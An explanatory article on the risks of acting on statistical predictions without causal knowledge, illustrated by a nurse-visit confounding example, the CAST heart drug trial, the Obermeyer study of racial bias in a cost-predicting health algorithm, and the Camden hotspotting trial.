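# Risks of acting on statistical patterns without knowing their causes

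## How predicting an outcome differs from changing it

Hospitals, police forces and welfare agencies use statistical patterns in their records on millions of people to decide whom to help, watch or investigate. They usually rely on a predictive model, a formula that estimates how likely an outcome is from what the agency knows about a person. Developers fit the formula to past cases with a recorded outcome, such as a hospital admission or an arrest. This recorded outcome is called the model's label. More than 60% of Americans live in places where courts consult a predictive model when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025).

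A model can correctly predict who will come to harm and still be a bad guide to what to do about it. For example, an agency may accurately predict how likely a person is to enter hospital but be wrong about whether a nurse's visit would keep that person out. Acting on predictions also alters later records. Police who patrol where a forecast sends them will record more crime there (a feedback loop), and some forecasts change the outcome they predict (performative prediction).

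### Seeing and doing

Statisticians write P(Y | X) for the probability of Y among people for whom X happens to hold. Predictive models estimate this quantity. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation P(Y | do(X)) for the probability of Y if X "were enforced uniformly over the population" (Pearl, 2009, *Causal inference in statistics*). The effect of an intervention is the difference between two probabilities of this second kind, one for taking the action and one for not taking it.

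*Epidemiology, genetic epidemiology and Mendelian randomisation* gives the example of stained fingers. Smoking stains fingers and causes lung cancer, so P(cancer | stained fingers) is high. A doctor could reasonably use the stain as a warning sign, but scrubbing it off would not change the risk of cancer.

The mistake is harder to spot in most real cases. Suppose a health service looks after 1,000 frail older people and 1,000 robust ones. It sends nurses to visit some of them at home, hoping to keep them out of hospital, and the nurses sensibly visit mostly the frail.

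| Group | Nurse visits | Hospital admissions | No visits | Hospital admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 800 | 320 (40%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| Robust | 200 | 10 (5%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 330 (33%) | 1,000 | 180 (18%) |

Visited people did better than unvisited people among both the frail and the robust. Visits look dangerous in the bottom row only, where 33% of the visited people entered hospital and 18% of the others did. That row misleads because 80% of the visited people are frail, compared with 20% of the unvisited. Frailty is a confounder here, a factor that influences both who receives an action and how they fare.

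To get the do-quantities, keep the rates within each group and change the mix of people to that of the whole population, which is half frail and half robust. If nurses visited everyone, admissions would run at 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5%. If they visited no one, the figure would be 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%. So visits cut admissions by 7.5 percentage points. With S for frailty, the calculation is

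P(Y | do(X)) = Σₛ P(Y | X, S = s) · P(S = s)

whereas the ordinary conditional probability is

P(Y | X) = Σₛ P(Y | X, S = s) · P(S = s | X).

The two formulas differ only in the last term, which sets the weight of each group. The ordinary formula uses the groups' shares among those who got visits (80 to 20), while the causal formula uses their shares among everyone (50 to 50).

This only works if frailty came before the visits and nothing else confounds the comparison, and the table cannot confirm either condition. Suppose instead that the service had chosen whom to visit by lottery, and that "frail" describes people's condition a year later. Perhaps the nurses told people to rest, and they lost strength. The table could contain the same numbers, but frailty would now be a consequence of the visits, the bottom row would be the correct comparison, and visits would raise admissions by 15 points.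 Collecting more records of the same kind would not reveal which explanation is true; someone has to know how the records came about. Pearl concludes more generally that confounding bias "cannot be detected or corrected by statistical methods alone". Also, if the nurses had visited every frail person, there would be no data on how frail people fare without visits.

### What random assignment adds

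Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a visit. A randomized trial avoids this problem by using chance to decide who is visited. If a coin toss decides for each of the 2,000 people, each group will have about 500 frail and 500 robust people. Roughly 200 frail and 25 robust people in the visited group then enter hospital, or 22.5%, compared with 250 frail and 50 robust people in the other group, or 30%. The crude comparison of these rates now correctly estimates the effect of the visits, without anyone having to measure frailty.

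Assigning people by coin flip also tends to balance factors that nobody recorded. Liu and colleagues give the example of a judge or caseworker who decides partly on a person's demeanor, which analysts can't adjust for because it isn't in any database. Chance can still leave the two groups somewhat uneven, but the imbalance shrinks as the trial grows, and statisticians can calculate how large it is likely to be.

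### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Bigger, Weld and Rolnitzky (1982), in *Which postinfarction ventricular arrhythmias should be treated?*, recorded the heartbeats of 430 survivors for 24 hours and followed them for at least a year. About a quarter had ten or more extra beats an hour, and these patients were 2.6 times as likely to die within the year as the others. Extra beats tended to occur with other dangers, such as a weakened left ventricle, but they still predicted death after the researchers allowed for other risk factors. Drugs could control about 90% of these arrhythmias, but the researchers noted that no definitive trial had yet tested whether controlling them would save lives.

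Doctors often prescribed the drugs anyway, as Echt, Liebson and colleagues note in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (1991). Their choice was understandable, because the abnormal heartbeats predicted death even after statistical adjustment, and the drugs got rid of those beats.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, began enrolling patients in 1987 to find out whether this worked. According to *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a description of the data by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, patients needed at least six extra beats an hour and a low enough ejection fraction, the share of blood that the main pumping chamber expels with each beat. The limit was 55% for those within 90 days of their heart attack and 40% after that. Doctors first gave everyone the drugs openly. Only patients who tolerated them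 and had the response doctors wanted, a drop of at least 80% in extra beats, went on to the randomized stage. There they were randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which.

By the end of March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 recruits had reached that stage. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), against 22 of the 725 taking placebo (3.0%), according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). The relative risk was 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The investigators stopped both drugs. Journal Watch gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%). A third drug, moricizine, continued in a follow-up trial, CAST-II. The investigators also stopped that trial early, after too many cardiac deaths in the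 first two weeks of treatment, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*.

Patients on the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on placebo. If extra beats were only a harmless sign of a damaged heart, like stained fingers in a smoker, that would explain why suppressing them did no good, but not why more patients died. The drugs must have done something else to the heart as well. CAST cannot show what extra beats do in themselves, because it randomized drugs rather than heartbeats. In practice, do(X) always involves bringing X about by a particular means, and the means has effects of its own.

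CAST's evidence is also limited to the kind of patient who took part. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a later review, accepts the warning for heart-attack survivors but argues that cardiologists then extended it to people with quite different heart conditions, without direct evidence.

### Why accuracy scores give no warning

Developers usually judge a predictive model on discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the model ranks people by risk. The common measure is the AUC, which is the chance that a random person with the outcome scores higher than a random person without it, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Calibration is how closely predicted rates match observed rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the people with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome.

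A model can be well calibrated without ranking people well, and the reverse. A model that gives all 2,000 people in the home-visit example the average risk of 25.5% is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5. Halving all of a good model's scores leaves its ranking unchanged but makes it badly calibrated.

A model that uses only whether a nurse visits predicts a 33% risk of admission for people who are visited and 18% for everyone else. A better model that also uses frailty predicts the four rates in the table. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has an AUC of 0.60 and the second 0.73. A manager who took the first model's predictions as advice would cancel the visits, and admissions would rise from 510 to 600. The manager could not have foreseen this from the model's calibration or AUC, because both measures concern P(Y | X) and the decision depends on P(Y | do(X)).

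### High risk and high benefit

An average effect can hide large differences between people. Home visits prevent ten admissions for every hundred frail people and five for every hundred robust ones. If the nurses can manage only 1,000 visits, those visits should go to frail people. Here, risk targeting (choosing people by how likely a bad outcome is) and benefit targeting (choosing them by how much the intervention should help) pick the same people.

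The rankings by risk and by benefit agree here partly by luck. They must agree if an action cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion, since benefit is then baseline risk times a constant. *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (2026) derives the average version of this formula from the assumption that treatment helps only people who would otherwise have had the event. But the proportion can vary from person to person. If visits lowered the risk of the frail only from 50% to 47%, the robust would gain more from each visit, even though the frail would still have five times the risk.

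*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analyzed two randomized trials of texts and emails reminding over 53,000 New York college students to renew their financial-aid applications. The reminders raised filing by the deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018. Students with middling chances of filing responded best, perhaps because they were close enough to filing that a reminder could be enough. If a college could remind only some of its students, the researchers estimated that choosing those least likely to file, who seem to need it most, would do very poorly. In one of the two years, reminding a well-chosen half of the students would have achieved about 75% of the benefit of reminding all of them.

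Risk scores can still be useful for targeting. Estimates of individual effects were noisy in these trials, and the approach that worked best used an ordinary prediction of who would file as an input to a simple model of the effect. Liu and colleagues add that an agency may have moral reasons to put the worst-off first even where others would gain more. That choice is defensible, but the agency should make it deliberately.

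### When a prediction is enough

Plenty of decisions need no causal knowledge about the outcome at all. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare a policymaker who considers a rain dance during a drought with one who considers taking an umbrella to work. The dance is worth doing only if dancing causes rain. The umbrella requires only a forecast, because carrying it has no influence on the weather. They express this with a payoff π that depends on an action X₀ and an outcome Y:

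dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) · (∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct value of the action. It depends on the outcome Y, so estimating it requires predicting Y. The term ∂Y/∂X₀ is the effect of the action on the outcome, which is zero for an umbrella because carrying one doesn't change whether it rains. A rain dance has no direct value, so only its effect on rain matters.

The home-visit records can also help with decisions that require only a prediction. A hospital manager deciding how many beds to staff can plan for 510 admissions without knowing why any of them happen, as long as the nurses keep visiting the same sort of people.

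Kleinberg and colleagues think such problems are common, and their main example is hip and knee replacement among patients on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people. The operation brings months of pain and then years of benefit, so it is futile for someone who will soon die of something else. They fitted a model on 65,395 patients and tested it on another 32,695. They excluded deaths in the first month because the surgery itself might have caused them. Between one and twelve months after surgery, 4.2% of all patients died, compared with 43.5% of the 1% with the highest predicted risk, according to the paper's table (its text gives 56%). In their simulation, giving the riskiest tenth's operations to eligible patients at lower risk would avert 10,512 futile procedures and redirect $158 million a year.

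Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, reply that few real problems resemble the umbrella example. They report finding none in which one could identify the best intervention without causal modeling. They have a point even about joint replacement, because how much the operation helps a given patient is a causal question. Kleinberg and colleagues could set that question aside only because they treated the medical benefits as well understood. The highest-risk patients may also have stood to gain the most, but the evidence on this was indirect, such as how often patients had seen a doctor about joint pain.

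Still, many decisions don't require identifying the best intervention. A manager staffing beds, for example, isn't looking for the best way to improve the district's health. Prediction is enough when the action doesn't affect the predicted outcome and the decision-maker already knows what acting is worth in each case. Joint replacement roughly meets both conditions, but home visits fail the first because their purpose is to change the outcome.

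### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Another difficulty is that the records measure a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Hospital admissions, for example, stand in for poor health, just as an insurer might use spending in place of illness. Proxies are prone to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and commonly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*).

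Suppose the health service pays hospital managers a bonus for low admissions. They turn away borderline cases, so admissions fall without anyone becoming healthier. Admissions may have tracked health quite well before the bonus broke that link. Confounding can make a comparison misleading from the start, even when nobody is chasing a target, as with the 33% and 18% in the home-visit table. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) similarly separate cases where a decision-maker's own action breaks the link between measure and goal from cases where someone has merely overlooked a shared cause.

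Confounding and manipulation need different remedies. A randomized trial or a sound statistical adjustment deals with confounding, but neither stops people from manipulating a measure once their pay depends on it.

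## Health spending used as a measure of medical need

US hospitals and insurers often use a patient's future health spending as a proxy for how much care the patient needs. Spending rises with need because sicker people usually get more treatment, but it also depends on how easily people can get to a doctor and whether they trust the one they see. The proxy can therefore mislead even when nobody is manipulating it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that hospitals use to pick patients for extra help. The algorithm predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

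### The program and its score

Hospitals' high-risk care management programs give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, additional primary care appointments and closer coordination of their treatment, in the hope of preventing emergencies. The programs are expensive, so hospitals have to choose which patients to enroll. By industry estimates, commercial tools for making this choice score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

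At the large academic hospital in the study, each patient received a score during the program's yearly enrollment period. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the program. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent their primary care doctors background information and asked the doctors to consider enrolling them.

The algorithm's inputs were age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, all taken from the previous year's insurance claims. The developer left out race and trained the algorithm to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year.

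There were practical reasons to use spending. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer called cost "a very efficient way" to summarize someone's needs and said it takes no data cleaning. The programs are also partly meant to save money. Predicting cost was standard across the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms in 2016, it measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

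### Equal costs and unequal health

Outside researchers can rarely examine a commercial algorithm's inputs and label. Obermeyer and colleagues had both, along with its scores and the patients' later health records. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients, all insured, from 2013 to 2015.

The score was well calibrated for cost among both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Someone who audited the algorithm against cost, the outcome it was trained to predict, would have found almost no racial bias.

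The researchers then compared the health of patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. At a given score, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. They also had worse kidney function and more severe anemia. The researchers did not observe resulting deaths, but calculated from earlier trials and long-term studies that the blood pressure gap implies a 7.6% difference in mortality and the blood sugar gap a 30% difference.

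The researchers checked in several ways whether the program had created these gaps by improving the health of the people it enrolled, and they ruled out a large effect.

To express the gap in places in the program, researchers ran a simulation. It swapped a White patient just above the cutoff with a Black patient just below it if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the two patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cutoff at the 97th percentile, the Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

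The second figure, 46.5%, measures the size of the disparity, not the share of Black patients a better algorithm would select. The simulation used the conditions patients had that year, which nobody knows at the time of enrollment, and it replaced White patients with Black patients but never the reverse. When the researchers later trained models on better labels, Black patients made up far less than 46.5% of those selected.

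### Why an accurate prediction of cost is a biased prediction of health

Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Holding the specific illnesses constant narrows the gap to $1,144. Black patients also had less spending on inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and more on emergency visits and dialysis.

This does not show up in a simple average. Black patients cost more overall, $8,442 a year compared with $7,540 for White patients, because they had more active conditions, an average of 1.90 compared with 1.20.

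Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending but do not establish how much each contributes. Poorer patients, even those with insurance, have more trouble getting transport and time off work. Doctors may treat Black patients differently, and Black patients may trust doctors less. The researchers cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up significantly more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor.

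Whatever the reasons, some algebra shows what the gap does to the score. Let H be a patient's number of conditions, C next year's cost and R the score. Suppose each condition adds β dollars on average, and Black patients cost δ dollars less than White patients with the same H:

E[C | H, White] = α + βH

E[C | H, Black] = α + βH − δ

If the score is calibrated for cost in both groups, then at any score r

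E[C | R = r, Black] = E[C | R = r, White].

Assume that everything else that affects spending averages out the same in both groups at a given score. Then

α + β·E[H | R = r, Black] − δ = α + β·E[H | R = r, White]

and therefore

E[H | R = r, Black] − E[H | R = r, White] = δ/β.

If δ is above zero, Black patients must be sicker than White patients with the same score. More data or a better way of fitting the model would not help, because the result follows from predicting cost correctly.

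The study's averages imply that δ/β is roughly half a condition. Black patients had 0.7 more conditions than white patients and cost $902 more. Without the $1,801 gap, they would have cost about $2,700 more, so β is around $3,900 per condition. The measured difference at the 97th percentile was a full condition, so a straight line only crudely describes how costs rise with illness.

### Why leaving out race did not help

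The algorithm did not receive patients' race, but it did receive their costs from the previous year. Patients who got little treatment for their illnesses one year will probably get little the next, so past costs carry much of the racial gap into the prediction. In the lecture slides *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, Autor (2025) explains that a label can be correct on average but too low for Black patients and too high for White ones, and that a model can reproduce this error if its other inputs reveal race.

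*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) derives a similar result for models that select applicants. Suppose past decisions favored men, and a model predicts those decisions perfectly from the applications. Using those decisions as the label then adds bias to the model's scores equal to the size of the favoritism multiplied by how strongly the inputs indicate an applicant's gender. If the inputs reveal nothing about gender, the label adds no bias of this kind.

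A model trained on a bad label might do better with less information. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, tested this idea on artificial records that Obermeyer's team had released to imitate the hospital's real ones. They trained two models to predict cost. One used all 150 available inputs, including demographics and past spending, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. They compared how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. At every program size, the smaller model found more of these high-need patients and selected more Black patients.

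Their explanation is a general condition for when to drop an input. Let Y be the outcome that matters, Y′ the label, Z the input in question and X all the other inputs. If the model is linear in Z, leaving Z out improves predictions of Y whenever

sign E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] = −sign E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)].

Dropping an input Z helps if, among people who are alike in every other recorded respect, Z goes up with the label but down with the real outcome, or the reverse. It also helps if Z has no association with the real outcome among such people. If the label differs from the truth only by random noise, the usual advice to include more inputs generally holds.

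Analysts can rarely observe Y, so they have to argue for the sign of its covariance from what they know about the setting. If they do have good data on Y, they can usually just train on it, so dropping inputs is mostly useful when no better label is available.

A model that predicts spending only from current illnesses would give equally ill patients the same score, whatever their race. Because less is generally spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, the model would tend to overestimate spending for Black patients and underestimate it for White patients. It would therefore fail an audit that the commercial algorithm passed, which checked whether predicted costs matched actual costs for each race, even though it would treat equally ill patients more equally.

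### Three labels compared

Obermeyer and colleagues had better labels, so they trained three new models that differed only in the outcome they predicted. The outcomes were total cost, avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. None of the models received race as an input. The researchers trained them on two thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third.

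The table describes the 3% of patients to whom each model gave the highest scores.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share of the selected group was almost twice as high with the chronic-conditions model as with the total-cost model. A developer comparing only the models' accuracy might have thought the choice of label unimportant, because all three models did reasonably well on all three outcomes.

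The middle row is relevant to a hospital that mainly wants to save money. Care management saves money mostly by preventing crises, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. The cost of emergencies and hospital stays is therefore a better target than total cost even on financial grounds, and choosing it would have raised the Black share from 14.1% to 21.0%. Switching the target from total cost to chronic conditions hardly changed the share of avoidable costs that the model captured, which went from 18.7% to 18.2%.

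### What doctors did with the scores

Doctors and administrators made the final decision for most patients, and they might have corrected the algorithm's errors. Of the patients who enrolled (1.3% of the sample), 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled the same share of patients from each band of scores but picked them at random, the figure would have been 18.3%. The researchers conclude that doctors made up for a small part of the bias, but by their own test a difference this size could easily be due to chance (P = 0.83).

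Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the Black share to 26.9%. Enrolling the same number of people by predicted health, regardless of commercial score, would have raised it to 29.2%. That group would have accounted for 7.6% of all active chronic conditions, compared with 3.3% for the patients who actually enrolled. The simulations leave out eligibility rules and other practical constraints, so the hospital probably could not have achieved the whole difference.

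### The 84% reduction in bias

The researchers contacted the algorithm's developer after finishing their analysis. The developer repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured people and found the same problem. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients.

The two teams then kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the disparity, because they changed little else.

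This result comes from a test, though. The paper describes putting better labels into the product as a goal for a future round of development and gives no data on patients selected with the new index.

### Limits of the evidence

The detailed findings on blood pressure, blood sugar and doctors' decisions come from one health system. The developer found the basic disparity outside that system too, but its analysis covered only the same algorithm. Other products that predict cost probably have the same flaw wherever less is spent on one group than on another that is equally ill, and the size of the flaw will depend on the size of that gap.

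The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. A condition enters the records only if someone diagnoses it, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) lists underdiagnosis and barriers to care among the sources of bias in medical labels. If Black patients at this hospital had more undiagnosed illness, the true gap was larger than the study found, and a model trained on diagnoses would still underestimate their needs. The laboratory results partly protect against this, but only for patients whose doctors ordered the tests.

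The biggest gap in the evidence is how much exclusion from the program harmed the Black patients who narrowly missed the cutoff. Nobody followed them, and the study did not measure how much the program helps patients. The hospital's assumption that the neediest patients benefit most also needs evidence. The score's stated purpose was to select the sickest patients, and the study does show that the hospital was not doing so.

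### Industry and regulation since 2019

The paper did not name the algorithm, but Morse, in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, identified its developer as Optum, a large health services company. Optum called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems use many kinds of data besides cost to select patients. The program is supposed to work that way, but at the hospital in the study, the extra information made little difference to the racial mix of the people who enrolled.

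Eight of the top US health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment to Scientific American. The researchers offered free help to other organizations that wanted to remove bias from their algorithms, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*.

Developers still predict cost. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* (2024) describes a model for patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Its developers checked the cost predictions for bias by comparing predicted with observed costs in each racial and ethnic group, a check that Optum's algorithm would have passed. They also predicted hospital and emergency visits and compared the error rates across groups. This is a better test, but it still measures the use of care rather than the need for it.

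In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) updated its rules under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programs, to cover "patient care decision support tools". Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* explains that the term includes both software and paper tools, such as triage flowcharts, as long as they support clinical decisions. A score that prompts a doctor to consider enrolling a patient seems to qualify. According to the American College of Radiology, health care organizations had until May 1, 2025 to comply and must make reasonable efforts to identify where they use such tools. The college added that changing priorities, a reorganization of the department and the removal of online guidance had made future enforcement uncertain.

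A federal court later struck down provisions of the 2024 rule that had expanded the definition of sex discrimination, according to LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination*. HHS (2026) announced in June that the rule's "core protections" remained in effect, so the requirements for decision tools appear to stand. Their effect will depend on what hospitals check, since a list of inputs would not have revealed the problem with this model.

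### Methods for finding a bad label

Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026) want reviewers to ask about labels before anyone examines a model's performance. Their article, *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, offers ten prompts that ethics committees and journal editors can use to check whether a study's targets, proxies and labels support its claims. They point out that a model can satisfy fairness metrics while predicting the wrong thing, because those metrics don't test the label itself. The prompts take little effort to use, but the article is a viewpoint and does not test whether they help reviewers catch more bad labels.

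*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical method called AEquity. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses records and then tries to reconstruct them. The researchers train it on growing samples from one group of patients and measure how quickly its errors shrink, which lets them estimate how many patients the network needs to learn what the group looks like. They make separate estimates for Black and White patients whom a given label marks as high-risk. If the two estimates differ a lot, the label probably selects different sorts of people in each group.

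Researchers tested AEquity on the three labels from the Obermeyer study, using only 1,024 patients, half of them Black. With total cost as the label, the estimated number of patients required differed between the groups by 0.47 on a base-2 logarithmic scale among high-risk patients (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52), so one group required about 1.4 times as many patients as the other. With chronic conditions as the label, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero (−0.04 to 0.16). Among low-risk patients, the groups differed under every label, but least under chronic conditions.

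From a small sample, AEquity picked the label that the original study had favored. But the answer was already known, and the method could find it only because chronic conditions were among the options. Gulamali and colleagues could not examine label bias in chest X-rays because they had no better labels to compare with the existing ones. They also acknowledge that the method cannot confirm why a label is biased. A small difference shows only that the selected Black and White patients resemble each other, not that they are the patients who most need help.

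Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, tests directly whether a model is predicting the wrong thing. The analyst names an outcome that the model should not be predicting, Ỹ, and one or more acceptable measures of what it should predict, Y₁ to Yₘ. After recalibrating the model for each outcome, the analyst compares its average errors, or losses L. The model passes if

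E[L(Ỹ)] > E[L(Yⱼ)] for every j,

meaning that it predicts each acceptable outcome better than the forbidden one. Coston designed the test so that a model that violates this condition will rarely pass. Failing is less informative, because a sound model can fail too, for example when there is too little data. In an example about admissions, the model passed when the forbidden outcome was gender but not when it was race.

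For a care management score, an analyst could name high spending as the forbidden outcome and several measures of illness as the acceptable ones. The analyst would need to already suspect spending and have reasonable data on illness.

Checking for one suspected problem can also leave others undiscovered. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) returned to the care management case and compared a model trained on cost with one trained on the number of conditions, after converting both to predictions of illness. Training on conditions reduced the racial gap by 0.47 conditions (interval 0.35 to 0.58), close to the half a condition calculated roughly from the original study's averages. The audit also found a larger gap between the sexes in the cost-trained model, which overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's. This gap was only 0.11 conditions for the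 commercial score, and the model trained on conditions showed none.

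## The Camden program for frequent hospital patients

Like the programs that use Optum's algorithm, a program in Camden, New Jersey, offered extra care to selected patients, in this case people who kept returning to hospital. Researchers measured how much the extra care helped them, which the study of Optum's algorithm did not do. Hospitals and insurers like such programs because 5% of Americans account for half of the country's health spending in a given year, and 1% for almost a quarter. Choosing patients by their past hospital stays is a form of risk targeting, based on the assumption that the people most likely to return to hospital are also those whom extra care would help most.

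### How the program worked

The physician Jeffrey Brenner founded the Camden Coalition of Healthcare Providers, which ran the program. Its staff used daily data from local hospitals to find frequent patients while they were still on the ward, an approach called hotspotting. A 2011 New Yorker article by Atul Gawande made the program famous, and federal money helped other cities copy it.

There was little evidence at the time that the program worked. *Health Care Hotspotting* (Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) cites only two earlier evaluations. One compared the spending of 36 patients before and after they joined, and the other compared 149 patients in four other places with similar people outside the program. Finkelstein and her colleagues ran a randomized trial with the Coalition.

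To qualify, a patient had to be an adult Camden resident who was in hospital and had also been hospitalized at least once in the previous six months. Patients also had to have at least two chronic conditions and two further difficulties, such as homelessness, drug use or five or more medications. Fewer than 0.5% of the city's residents met these criteria, but they accounted for 11% of its hospital spending.

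After patients went home, a team of nurses, social workers and community health workers visited them, went with them to medical appointments, and helped them manage their medications and apply for benefits. The average patient received 7.6 home visits and 8.8 phone calls. Half of the patients stayed in the program for more than three months.

### The trial's results

Between June 2014 and September 2017, recruiters enrolled 800 patients and assigned them at random to the program or to usual care. Within 180 days of leaving hospital, 62.3% of the program group and 61.7% of the control group had returned. After the researchers adjusted for age, earlier admissions and a few other factors, the difference was 0.82 percentage points (95% confidence interval −5.97 to 7.61). The program also had no significant effect on days in hospital, hospital charges or deaths, but it raised the share of people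 receiving food assistance by 4.6 percentage points.

The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit, but its confidence interval rules out a fall of more than about 6 percentage points, or roughly a tenth of the control group's rate. Trials of other programs for patients leaving hospital had reported reductions of 15% to 45%, but those patients were older, had simpler needs and had used hospitals much less.

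### Regression to the mean

The share of the Coalition's patients who entered hospital was 38 percentage points lower in the six months after enrollment than in the six months before. If the Coalition had looked only at these patients, the program would have seemed a great success. The table compares the two groups, leaving out the stay during which patients enrolled.

| | Program group | Control group |
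|---|---|---|
| Share admitted, six months before | about 100% | about 100% |
| Share admitted, six months after | 62.3% | 61.7% |
| Average admissions, 7–12 months before | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Average admissions, six months before | 1.72 | 1.78 |
| Average admissions, six months after | 1.52 | 1.54 |

The entry rule explains the first row. The program accepted only people with a hospital admission in the previous six months, so the share admitted in that period had to be about 100%, and it was almost certain to fall afterwards.

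Suppose 1,000 people each have a steady 62% chance of entering hospital in any half-year. About 620 do so in the first half-year, and a program enrolls them. Each still has a 62% chance in the next half-year, so about 384 go back. The program's records show the hospitalization rate falling from 100% to 62%, although nobody's health has changed. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which people selected for an extreme result tend to be closer to their own average at the next measurement.

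In reality some people are much likelier to enter hospital than others. If p is a person's chance of admission in a half-year, and it stays constant, the share of enrolled people who return in the next half-year is

E[p²] / E[p].

When people's chances of entering hospital differ, the average chance among enrolled patients is higher than the overall average E[p], so the program does find high-risk people. But it is below 100% unless everyone who enrolled was certain to enter hospital. A program can therefore predict risk well and still be followed by a large fall in admissions that it did nothing to cause.

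Patients' chances of being hospitalized also change over time. J-PAL's *Health Care Hotspotting in the United States*, a summary by a research center that promotes randomized trials, explains that programs often find people while their illnesses are flaring up, and that many of them then improve anyway. In Camden, average admissions in the program group rose from 0.74 to 1.72 in the half-year before enrollment, then fell to 1.52. This decline is much less impressive than a 38-point fall, and the control group had the same decline without the program.

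The choice of starting period can reverse the result. Compared with the period 12 to 18 months before enrollment, the share of program patients who entered hospital rose by 29 percentage points. Someone using that comparison might have concluded that the nurses were making people ill. The randomized comparison avoids both mistakes because the two groups had met the same entry rule at the same point in their illnesses.

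### Why the program did not reduce readmissions

Brenner thought that Camden lacked the housing and other support its patients needed. "We're coordinating to nowhere, essentially," he told the New York Times, as quoted in *The Camden Coalition Care Management Program Improved Intermediate Care Coordination* (Finkelstein, Cantor and colleagues, 2024).

Help may also have arrived too slowly. Staff aimed to visit patients within five days of their return home and get them to a medical office within seven, but met both goals for only 28% of patients. Many patients had no stable home or telephone, and doctors had few open appointments. The control group may have received more help than usual, because the Coalition was running a citywide campaign for prompt follow-up at the time.

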